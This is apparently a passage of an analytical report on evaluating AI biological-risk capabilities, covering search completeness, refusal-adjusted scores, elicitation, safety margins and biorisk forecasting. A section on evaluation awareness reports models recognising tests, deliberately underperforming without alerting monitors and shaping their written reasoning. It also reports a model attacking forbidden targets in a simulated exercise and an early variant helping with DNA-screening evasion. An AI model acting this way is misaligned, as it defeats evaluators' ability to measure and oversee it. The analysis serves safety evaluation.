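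This is somewhat reassuring about novices in the early stages of planning, but less so about experts, who could give the model better prompts, reject its bad ideas and build on its good ones. If the model deliberately underperformed because it detected a test, as thezvi suspects, the result is too reassuring even about novices. Experts can also dismiss the new ideas the exercise was meant to find because they are unfamiliar.

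The verdict may be compatible with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. OpenAI bases that claim partly on the Vals Science Index, which tests whether models can interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. A model could be good at investigating a scientist's idea but bad at thinking of one. If so, a creative expert working with a capable model deserves more attention than either alone, and the pilot did not test that combination.

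### How much searching is enough

European rules give developers a reason to do some open-ended testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must identify risks through a structured process that starts with the types of risk listed in an appendix and also considers information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses.

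The Code also expects testers to look for things not on the list. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a safety framework based on the Code that includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties" (METR, 2025). The framework treats exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming as separate activities, and adds a step for integrating the findings. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't tell developers when they have searched enough, so if they find nothing, they may have stopped too soon.

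Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose testers try 500 probes on a model and sort the findings into kinds. Some kinds turn up many times, while 12 turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of probes = 12/500 = 2.4%.

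This works because a finding that turned up in only one probe would be new to someone who had seen only the other 499. That is true of only 12 of the 500 probes, so at this stage of the search, about 12 probes in 500 reveal something new.

The 2.4% figure is also an estimate of how much future use will involve kinds of behaviour that the testers never saw. If people had a million conversations a day with the model, and these resembled the testers' probes, about 24,000 a day would involve such behaviour.

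When a search finds nothing, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. Something that appears in 0.6% of probes has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 500, because 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Finding nothing in 500 probes is therefore good evidence only against findings that would appear in more than about one probe in 170. A million probes would lower that limit to about three in a million. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in ten million conversations, an example from Williams and colleagues, would still have less than a 10% chance of appearing. These figures assume that testers recognise every dangerous finding. If they overlooked half, the limits would double.

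About 20% of the scientist's proposals in Lu and colleagues' automated search were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was clearly far from finished. That figure isn't comparable with the 2.4%, because the scientist was deliberately looking for novelty and a random sample of users would repeat each other much more.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future probes will resemble past ones, which may be badly wrong for attackers. Suppose an ability shows up in one in 10,000 of the testers' probes but one in 20 of an attacker's, because the attacker knows an obscure technique and keeps returning to it. The testers have about a 5% chance of finding the ability in 500 probes, while the attacker has a 92% chance of finding it in 50. Recruiting testers with different backgrounds would probably help more than running thousands more probes of the same type.

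The estimate also doesn't account for severity. The 12 findings that appeared once could all be harmless quirks, or one of them could help someone start an epidemic, and the estimate would be 2.4% either way. Counting only the severe findings doesn't help much, because there would usually be too few to support an estimate. The estimate depends, too, on how the testers sort their findings. If they split "protein design" into ten narrower kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the search will look less complete. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but testers shouldn't declare a model safe just because the estimate is low.

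### When the search is itself a hazard

One objection to searching at all is that a successful search creates dangerous knowledge. A test built around a known threat mostly repeats an existing idea, but a search for unnamed threats could produce the first description of a new one, which someone might then leak or steal. Automation would make this worse by producing long lists of tasks and reports on where a model did best. Lu and colleagues published their code and all their evaluation logs, which is fine for logic puzzles but would be reckless for a model's most alarming results in virology.

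Developers can reduce the danger by using benign proxies, as OpenAI does in EUREKA-Bench. If such a test leaks, an attacker learns something about enzymes or bacterial viruses but gets no new way to cause harm. Results from benign proxies may not carry over to dangerous problems, and nobody can check whether they do without running some of the dangerous tests.

OpenAI took a different approach in the pilot with the two pandemic experts, who worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the testing group. OpenAI published the overall verdict but withheld the specific findings, explaining in a passage Turner quotes that publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. Withholding the findings seems right, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the experts searched well. OpenAI could probably have said how many hours they spent and how many ideas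 they examined without helping an attacker. Secrecy also limits how many people can take part, which weakens a search that depends on testers having different ideas.

Supporters of these searches can also point out that attackers can run them without any of the precautions. The strength of this argument depends on what defenders could do with a discovery. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker would find and use a particular new threat anyway, and that a search by the developer adds two percentage points because its findings might leak. If nobody can do anything about the threat, the search raises the risk from 10% to 12%. If the warning lets defenders prevent half of the attacks, the risk falls to 6%. With these numbers, the search is worthwhile if the warning would prevent more than a sixth of the attacks.

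Testers have reason to search for unnamed dangerous capabilities before release, when the developer can still change the model, restrict access or withhold it. After an open-weight model is released, a discovery would be useful only if someone could strengthen defences elsewhere. Testers also have reason to stop early. Once they have good evidence that a model can produce credible new threats, working out the details of one would add little to the case for restricting the model and would make a leak much more harmful.

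## What a test result says about later use of the same model

A company may test a model for three weeks, but people may use it for years. Suppose a model scores 62% on a virology test in November. By spring its users may have learned to give it better instructions and connected it to better software, and the same model might then score 75%. A score is therefore roughly a lower bound on ability, because it shows that the model can do at least this well. (Only roughly, since leaked answers or a generous grader can push a score above the model's real ability.)

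Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Even good elicitation can leave a gap between the test score and what somebody later achieves with the model. The model may have refused questions it could have answered, the testers may have missed the best way of using it, or somebody may have trained it further after the test. Testers can estimate the effect of refusals from their own results, and they can get closer to the best way of using the model by trying harder, but they can't measure abilities that later training might add.

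### Ability hidden by refusals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a new version of its life sciences model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added no training data and did no new tuning. It changed only which questions the model will answer and who can use it, limiting access to organisations it approves.

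A model with the same weights can refuse more or fewer requests depending on how the developer configures it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra so that it can be made more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk.

OpenAI gave both models a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which it had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. Because the models have identical weights, this 15-point difference is unlikely to reflect extra knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, and that gap of almost 20 points is more than enough to explain the difference in scores. Dividing each score by the share of questions that the model didn't refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the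 two models would score about the same if neither refused any questions.

Testers can treat refusals in several ways, and the choice can change the score a lot. For example, if a model refuses 30 out of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly, it scores 56% when refusals count as wrong answers and 80% when they are excluded.

- If refusals count as wrong, it scores 56%. This is the best guide to how much help an ordinary user would get.
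- If the testers leave refusals out, it scores 56/70, or 80%. SecureBio does this. It assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be false, since the most hazardous questions could also be the hardest.
- If refusals count as correct, it scores 86%. OpenAI does this to allow for ability that safety training may be hiding. It is the highest score the model could have got in that run if it had answered everything.

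GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by OpenAI's method, above the 80% that the company treats as indicating High capability. That is lower than the 87.7% obtained by adding 9.4 to 78.3, probably because OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. If the model refused a question a few times but usually answered it correctly, the question already counted as correct.

Without the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 would have been just below the threshold and Astra far below it. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High thresholds on three of four tests after adjustment. OpenAI kept the High rating, which seems right because a rating meant to describe ability shouldn't fall when a developer makes a model more reluctant.

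Counting refusals as correct is a poor way to compare models. A model that refused every question would score 100%, and a developer could raise a model's adjusted score by making it refuse more, without teaching it anything. Readers need the refusal rate and the unadjusted score as well.

Some evidence suggests that leaving refusals out works reasonably well. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and all four scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test. But that test gives a model few reasons to refuse, so there may have been few refusals to correct for.

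Refusals can also change quickly. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA-order screening, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models in that configuration had refused every time. Variants with full safeguards also refused every time. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The early variant sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping, which is hard to score as either a refusal or an answer. SecureBio warns that such help could still transfer to harmful inputs.

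Switching off the external filters isn't enough to reveal what a model can do, because the model itself may have learned to refuse.

### Ability that nobody has drawn out yet

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work in several steps, and choosing the best of several answers. It compares these techniques by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique required extra training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

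A fivefold gain is large enough to undermine a compute threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but with a fivefold gain it could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. The estimates are old, and Davidson and colleagues calculated them from published results on particular benchmarks, not new experiments. They don't show how much the same techniques would add to a model from 2026, which may already use many of them.

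In newer measurements, the software around a model still makes a big difference to its score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. An assessor who saw only the lower score would have thought that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond Astra. Older models may benefit too. A commenter in an online discussion, kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a scorecard that lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an estimate of about 30% with the newer type of software. This estimate deserves little weight because it was relayed by a stranger.

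These are puzzles, and biology may respond less. Tools and several rounds of revision raised scores on DRYLAB-Bench too, but by less.

A correction to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra happens to show roughly how much web search added to one test score. The card first gave Astra's score on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test as 61.6%. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected this to 59.2% on 30 October because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not. The difference is only 2.4 points, perhaps because the test covers knowledge that is hard to find online, and some of it may be chance. But GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on the virology test by a similar margin, three points, so a mistake in the set-up could easily be mistaken for progress between generations.

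The correction was right for comparing models, which should all be tested under the same conditions. The higher figure is better for judging how dangerous Astra could be, since an attacker can search the web. Testers should therefore report both a standard run and a best-effort run.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). The extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can check code by running it, but a novice in biology may have to do an experiment to check each answer, which would remove most of the benefit.

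A test can miss an ability if its prompts don't bring it out. In its work on protein design, OpenAI got its GPT-6 models to switch between tasks by changing the prompt, without retraining them. For example, researchers could tell a model which two atoms formed a bond and ask it how the rest of the molecule would fit. Testing the same model only with multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this ability.

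Testers may also have much less time than an attacker. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. An attacker could spend months on one problem and use any technique published in the meantime. Testers have some advantages, such as access to a variant without safeguards and, in SecureBio's case, OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance, but these may not fully make up for the lack of time.

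### Ability added after the test

Prompting can't draw out something a model hasn't learned, but further training can add it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further. Even a thorough test of GPT-5.5 could not have measured what the extra training added. OpenAI did not use such extra training to make the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6.

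OpenAI did not publish new results outside biology for the earlier version because it considered the model's other abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.5. Retesting only what has changed is reasonable if the developer has identified the changes correctly. Training in biology could plausibly also make a model better at planning experiments or writing analysis code, so a few tests in neighbouring fields would be an easy precaution.

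A user may not notice that the model has changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that approved organisations will get the latest Rosalind models as they come out. On a test of genomic data analysis, with one attempt at each task, the success rate rose from 16.7% for version 5.5 to 37.7% for version 6. A university that had assessed "GPT-Rosalind" in June would have needed to repeat the assessment in November. Full version numbers are safer but not completely reliable. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

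A developer that runs a model on its own computers knows about every change to the model and can test the result. This isn't true of openly released models. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, points out that users can modify such a model and that its developer can no longer enforce safeguards. When developers assess a model for open release, they should therefore treat its refusals as temporary and ask what it could do after a capable group has modified it.

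### When a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well on the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Testers usually detect it by looking for remarks about graders or artificial set-ups in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Models now commonly remark that they may be being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's attempts showed awareness of the test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo used more artificial scenarios and found awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Giving a model more time to think may improve its performance, but it also gives the model more opportunity to notice the test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence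 about Astra's alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers intend).

A model could also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to, Astra could also deliberately underperform without alerting monitors designed to detect this. Because Astra was following instructions in these experiments, they don't show that it has ever chosen on its own to hold back on a biology test.

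GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and its biology results were mixed. Together, these findings cast more doubt on its low scores than on its high ones, because a model can give a wrong answer when it knows the right one but can't reliably answer a hard question correctly when it doesn't know the answer.

If a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on a test, a low score becomes much weaker evidence of safety, but a high score remains strong evidence of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model that tries its best will score high 95% of the time, and a harmless one will score low 95% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance of danger to 5%, and a high score raises it to 95%. Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hold back 40% of the time, so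 that it would score high only 57% of the time. A high score would still raise the chance of danger to 92%, but a low score would reduce it only to 31%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test is good evidence that it knows a lot of virology. Its weaker results, including the two pandemic experts' verdict, are less reliable because the model could have held back, though nobody has shown that it did. Chance could also explain the small declines on some tests.

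Awareness of being tested could also inflate some high scores. On an open-ended task, a model might infer what the grader would reward and write that. This would help it less on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has a fixed answer key.

In tests of conduct, an alarming result can be as misleading as a reassuring one. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulated cybersecurity exercise, but Astra had often considered that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result doesn't show that it would attack real targets.

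OpenAI tried to control for test awareness in its coding simulation by looking only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full comparison. Biology testers could do the same with their scores, and should be suspicious if a model did much worse when it mentioned being tested. However, this check would miss a model that suspected a test but didn't say so.

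### Calculating a safety margin

Assessors can allow for these gaps by requiring a safety margin, a distance between the measured score and the danger threshold. The simplest version adds the expected gains to the score:

projected score = measured score + elicitation gain + (monthly gain × months until the next test)

The elicitation gain is the amount that better use of existing techniques would add to the score today, and the monthly gain covers techniques and training that arrive later. The measured score should already be adjusted for refusals.

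Suppose, as an illustration, that the danger threshold is 80 and a model scores 62. Testers expect better elicitation to add 8 points and later improvements to add 2 points a month for the six months until the next test. The projected score is 62 + 8 + 12 = 82, so the model fails the margin test even though it is 18 points below the threshold today. It would have to score below 60 to pass.

The verdict depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely. With the same score of 62 and six months until the next test, the projected scores are:

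| Monthly gain | Elicitation gain of 4 | Elicitation gain of 8 | Elicitation gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| 2 points | 78 | 82 | 86 |
| 3 points | 84 | 88 | 92 |

A developer who wanted to release the model could get a pass by arguing for an elicitation gain of 4 instead of 8, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the lower figure wrong. The developer usually knows most about the model but also has the most to gain from a small margin. It would be better for an independent evaluator to propose the numbers, or at least for the developer to publish them before anyone sees the score.

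Evaluators could get some evidence of how quickly scores rise by taking a model they tested a year ago and retesting it with the best current techniques. If its score rose from 50 to 65 over those twelve months, a monthly gain of 1.25 points would be a reasonable starting assumption. An average can hide a sudden jump, however, since a single new tool might add ten points in a week. Evaluators should therefore look at the fastest rises on record as well as the typical one. Points also become harder to gain as a model approaches full marks, so a rate measured at 50 may not apply at 90.

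The interval between tests is the only number in the formula that a developer controls. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) increased fourfold. It also required them every three months to catch improvements in tuning and tools, since someone can build better software around a model without more training compute. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the three-month interval with a requirement to test again once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

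In the illustrative example, the time until the next test decides whether the model passes. With a new test after three months, the projected score is 62 + 8 + 6 = 76 and the model passes, but with a new test after six months, the score is 82 and it fails. Frequent testing can therefore justify a smaller margin, provided the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result. A developer can't restrict an openly released model, which on these numbers would reach the threshold after five months whether or not it was retested.

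## How far ahead biological risk can be forecast

A safety margin depends on a short-term forecast of how many points a model's score will rise by its next test. Deciding whether to pay for vaccine factories requires a forecast years ahead, and of epidemics rather than test scores.

Predictions about AI and biology can be about how well future models will score on tests, how much those models would help a real attacker, or how often people will attack. These are easy to confuse, but one can be right when another is wrong. For example, AI could soon outscore every virologist without a man-made pandemic following.

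A forecast of attacks is the most uncertain kind because it combines the uncertainty about scores and usefulness with uncertainty about people. Suppose each quantity in a calculation might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product of two such quantities could be off by a factor of about 4.7, and the product of three by about 6.7. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 27.

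### Why test scores are hard to predict

Developers can forecast one number quite well before a large training run. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave a probability of p to the piece that really came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and developers average this over billions of pieces. They train several small models, see how the average falls as training compute grows, and extend the curve to the large model. The curve often has roughly this form:

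loss = E + A / Cᵇ

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and b are numbers fitted to the small models.

Scores on a particular task are less predictable than loss, partly because small improvements can lower loss without changing a test score. If a model raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 5%, its loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 3.0. A test that marks only the model's most likely answer would probably record a failure both times. The score then jumps when a little more progress makes the right answer the most likely one.

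A small change in how accurately a model judges individual statements can produce a larger change in its score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because the model must judge every statement in a question correctly. If questions had five statements each and errors were independent, a model that judged 80% of statements correctly would get 33% of questions right, while one that judged 90% correctly would get 59%. So even if forecasters knew that a future model would judge between 80% and 90% of statements correctly, its score could still fall anywhere in a 26-point range.

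Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, of which virology is a tiny part, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at computer code while learning nothing about viruses. Developers measure loss before they add tools and further training, both of which can change test scores. A developer may therefore know months in advance that its next model will be better overall without knowing whether it will be better at virology.

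### A milestone that arrived years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, connected test scores with the risk of epidemics. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh.

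The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. AI had probably also met another milestone in the study, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

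An error of this size could ruin a plan. A government that expected the milestone in 2030, and wanted a defence that took three years to build, would have started work in 2027, five years too late. However, the model appeared within weeks of the survey, so the experts may have been wrong mainly about what AI could already do. That mistake is easier to fix than bad judgement about future progress, because organisers can show forecasters the latest scores, including those of unreleased models.

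The annual risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% when o3 came out. Experts who thought the milestone was at least five years away may have imagined a much more capable model reaching it. A survey conducted after o3's result supports this reading. Its respondents gave a median risk of 0.3%, even though its broader definition of an outbreak also covered events that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but the later respondents evidently didn't think that one virology score had made an epidemic five times as likely.

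In the first study, the median expert expected a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% with two sets of safeguards in place. In the first set, developers keep leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In the second, major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove almost nine tenths of the added risk. But the estimate assumes that the leading models are closed, so it gives little reassurance about a capable model that anyone can download.

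### Predicting how much a novice would benefit

The later survey concerned Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

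Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a virology test and overestimated it in a laboratory. Raising every forecast to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

Knowing more biology didn't make the forecasts more accurate either. The median virologist expected 40% of the group with models to succeed, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. With only 17 virologists, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat experts' confidence about novices as a measurement of what novices can do.

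Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, although the group's median forecast for the original trial had been wrong by 22 percentage points. In a trial of the same size, chance alone could produce any result from about 1% to 13%. Parry and colleagues see the narrower range of risk estimates in the second survey as a sign of growing consensus. But respondents had also seen each other's answers, so they may have agreed more without becoming more accurate.

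The respondents did think a different trial result should matter. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median respondent would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. These conditional forecasts are useful because someone can run the trial to find out which condition holds.

### What biological tools could not design

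For skilled users, the question is whether AI tools can help them make something new. In March 2025, a National Academies committee judged in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could already redesign toxins, though the harm would probably be local, and that they might be able to model a few specific features linked to disease severity. It found that no available tool could design a virus de novo, and it knew of no dataset that could be used to train one.

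About six months later, the researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced their Evo-designed genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Science published the peer-reviewed paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. Earlier work had mostly designed single genes or small groups of them. A whole genome is harder to design because its parts have to work together, and a single mutation can stop even a simple genome from working.

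The researchers used a well-studied phage, ΦX174, as their template. According to Drug Target Review, they designed and tested hundreds of candidate genomes to get the 16 that worked. Even if "hundreds" means only 200, more than nine in ten failed. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports that some of the 16 infected bacteria at least as well as the natural phage. One used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant evolutionary relative, so the designs were more than trivial copies of the template.

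It is harder to tell how much of this success came from the AI. A reviewer of the 2025 preprint, writing on PREreview, praised the laboratory work but complained that it lacked explicit baselines. If the team had tested as many genomes made by randomly changing ΦX174, for instance, some of those might have worked too.

The National Academies committee's strict claim that AI could not design a virus de novo still held after the phage work, because the committee defined de novo design as working without an existing example, and the phage researchers had one. But the committee also wrote that AI had not yet overcome any hurdle beyond designing molecules. Within six months, the phages had made that statement out of date, and they had also made it wrong to summarize the committee's verdict as "AI can't design viruses".

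The committee formally concluded that AI tools could not be used to design and then build transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic. The phage work does not contradict this, because these phages infect bacteria, not people, and designing one doesn't require a model to predict how a disease would spread through a human population. The researchers also had to make and test their designs.

The committee's list of warning signs held up better than its verdict. It advised officials to watch for four developments, including AI-enabled design of "fully replicating infectious agents". The phages arguably qualify, so the advice would have given officials a reason to reassess the risk in September 2025, before anyone had designed anything dangerous to people.

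### Does scarce data limit progress?

The National Academies based their judgement largely on the training data available. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Structure was convenient to learn because scientists could measure it directly. To design a dangerous human virus, a model would have to learn which genetic sequences produce which traits, such as how easily the virus spreads. Those traits also depend on the host and the environment.

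One database holds more than 15 million genetic sequences from the virus that causes Covid-19, but researchers have measured traits such as immune evasion for only a small fraction of them. Even with unusually good data on the harmless viruses used in gene therapy, designers need repeated rounds of building and testing to get what they want.

The phage result weakens this argument a little, because the researchers didn't need a large dataset of measured traits. They could compensate for the model's many failed designs by testing hundreds of them on bacteria, which is quick and safe. Nobody can quickly and safely test how well a virus spreads between people, so the shortage of data is probably a much bigger obstacle for human viruses than it was for phages.

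The committee also suggested that viral evolution might be chaotic, so that even the best tools could not predict it. Weather is chaotic too, but forecasts for tomorrow are still useful. Even if chaos prevents exact predictions, a model may still improve someone's odds.

It is also hard to predict how long a shortage of data will last. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to measure the missing traits, and the committee itself recommended that the United States collect more biological data for AI. But large datasets take time to build, which is why the National Academies call data a leading indicator and recommend an "if-then" strategy. For example, if researchers link large numbers of viral sequences to records of how outbreaks spread, evaluators should check for new models that predict transmissibility. This strategy gives useful warning about public datasets but would miss one that a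 company or government collected in secret.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics add that even a perfect design is only information. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone would have to physically make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it had any practical value. The National Academies go further and state that the capabilities of biological models don't affect the bottleneck in physical production.

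*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* applies similar reasoning to chatbots: knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm. It describes a RAND exercise in which 45 participants worked in teams to plan hypothetical biological attacks. Teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. That result is from early 2024 at the latest, and the teams only planned, so it is weak evidence about what today's models could help someone do in a laboratory.

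The sceptics are right that a better design still has to be made in a laboratory, and the trial with novices supports their emphasis on laboratory skill. Their argument is weaker for AI that can do laboratory work. The National Academies accept that better automated laboratories could reduce the bottleneck in building and testing, so the sceptics have identified an obstacle to watch but haven't shown how long it will last.

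### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, tries to convert a result about capability into a number of deaths. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

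expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. L is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection. Some of the report's tables label O as the share who would be stopped, but the detailed section uses it as a success rate. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

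In the main example, a randomised trial finds that 11% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree can make influenza virus with AI, compared with 1% without it. Experts also judge that AI helps such people write satisfactory attack plans. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with arrows where the example changes them.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
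| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Before the change, about 20,000 biology PhDs are capable of an attack (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attacks a year per million capable people, that gives 0.006 attacks a year. STEM graduates add about 0.0016 and others about 0.0005, for a total of roughly 0.008. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic (E) is 20%, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. The same calculation after the change gives 0.057 attacks a year and a 1.1% annual chance of an epidemic.

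Righetti gets 0.15% and 1.05% from simulations that draw each quantity from a range. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These are medians from the simulations, and lower than a simple multiplication by D, which is 2.5 million, would suggest.)

The ten-point rise among STEM graduates explains only part of the increase. Alone, it would raise the annual chance from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest comes from assuming that the same AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that more people would try if success seemed more likely, which doubles R. When added last, this doubling accounts for nearly half of the total increase, and no test of a model can measure it. The attack plans change nothing in the table because Righetti assumes that their benefit is roughly cancelled out by the lower ability of the people who could make a virus only with AI, compared with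 those who could make one without it.

In a further scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 because of the model's assumption that a new virus would be deadlier. Progress in design could therefore affect the size of attacks more than their frequency.

The 90% range for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to about 13% after it. These ranges overlap, so the example doesn't establish what the risk would be even if the trial came out exactly as described. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the report gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. These only mildly support the author's estimates, because the report they reviewed contained them.

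The model can still show which uncertainties research could reduce. A trial with about 100 people in each group would probably detect a rise from 1% to 11%, but no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

### What thirty quiet years can show

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, but the absence of a rare event is weak evidence about how likely it is. If the annual chance is p, the chance of 30 years without such an epidemic is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so 30 years without one can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above roughly that level.

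Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n years, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 3/n, or 10% after 30 years. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 years without an event, and lowering it to 0.15%, Righetti's starting estimate, would take 2,000.

We also can't tell from the record which of the two main estimates is closer to the truth. An annual risk of 0.15% would give a 96% chance of 30 quiet years, and an annual risk seven times as high, 1.05%, would still give a 73% chance.

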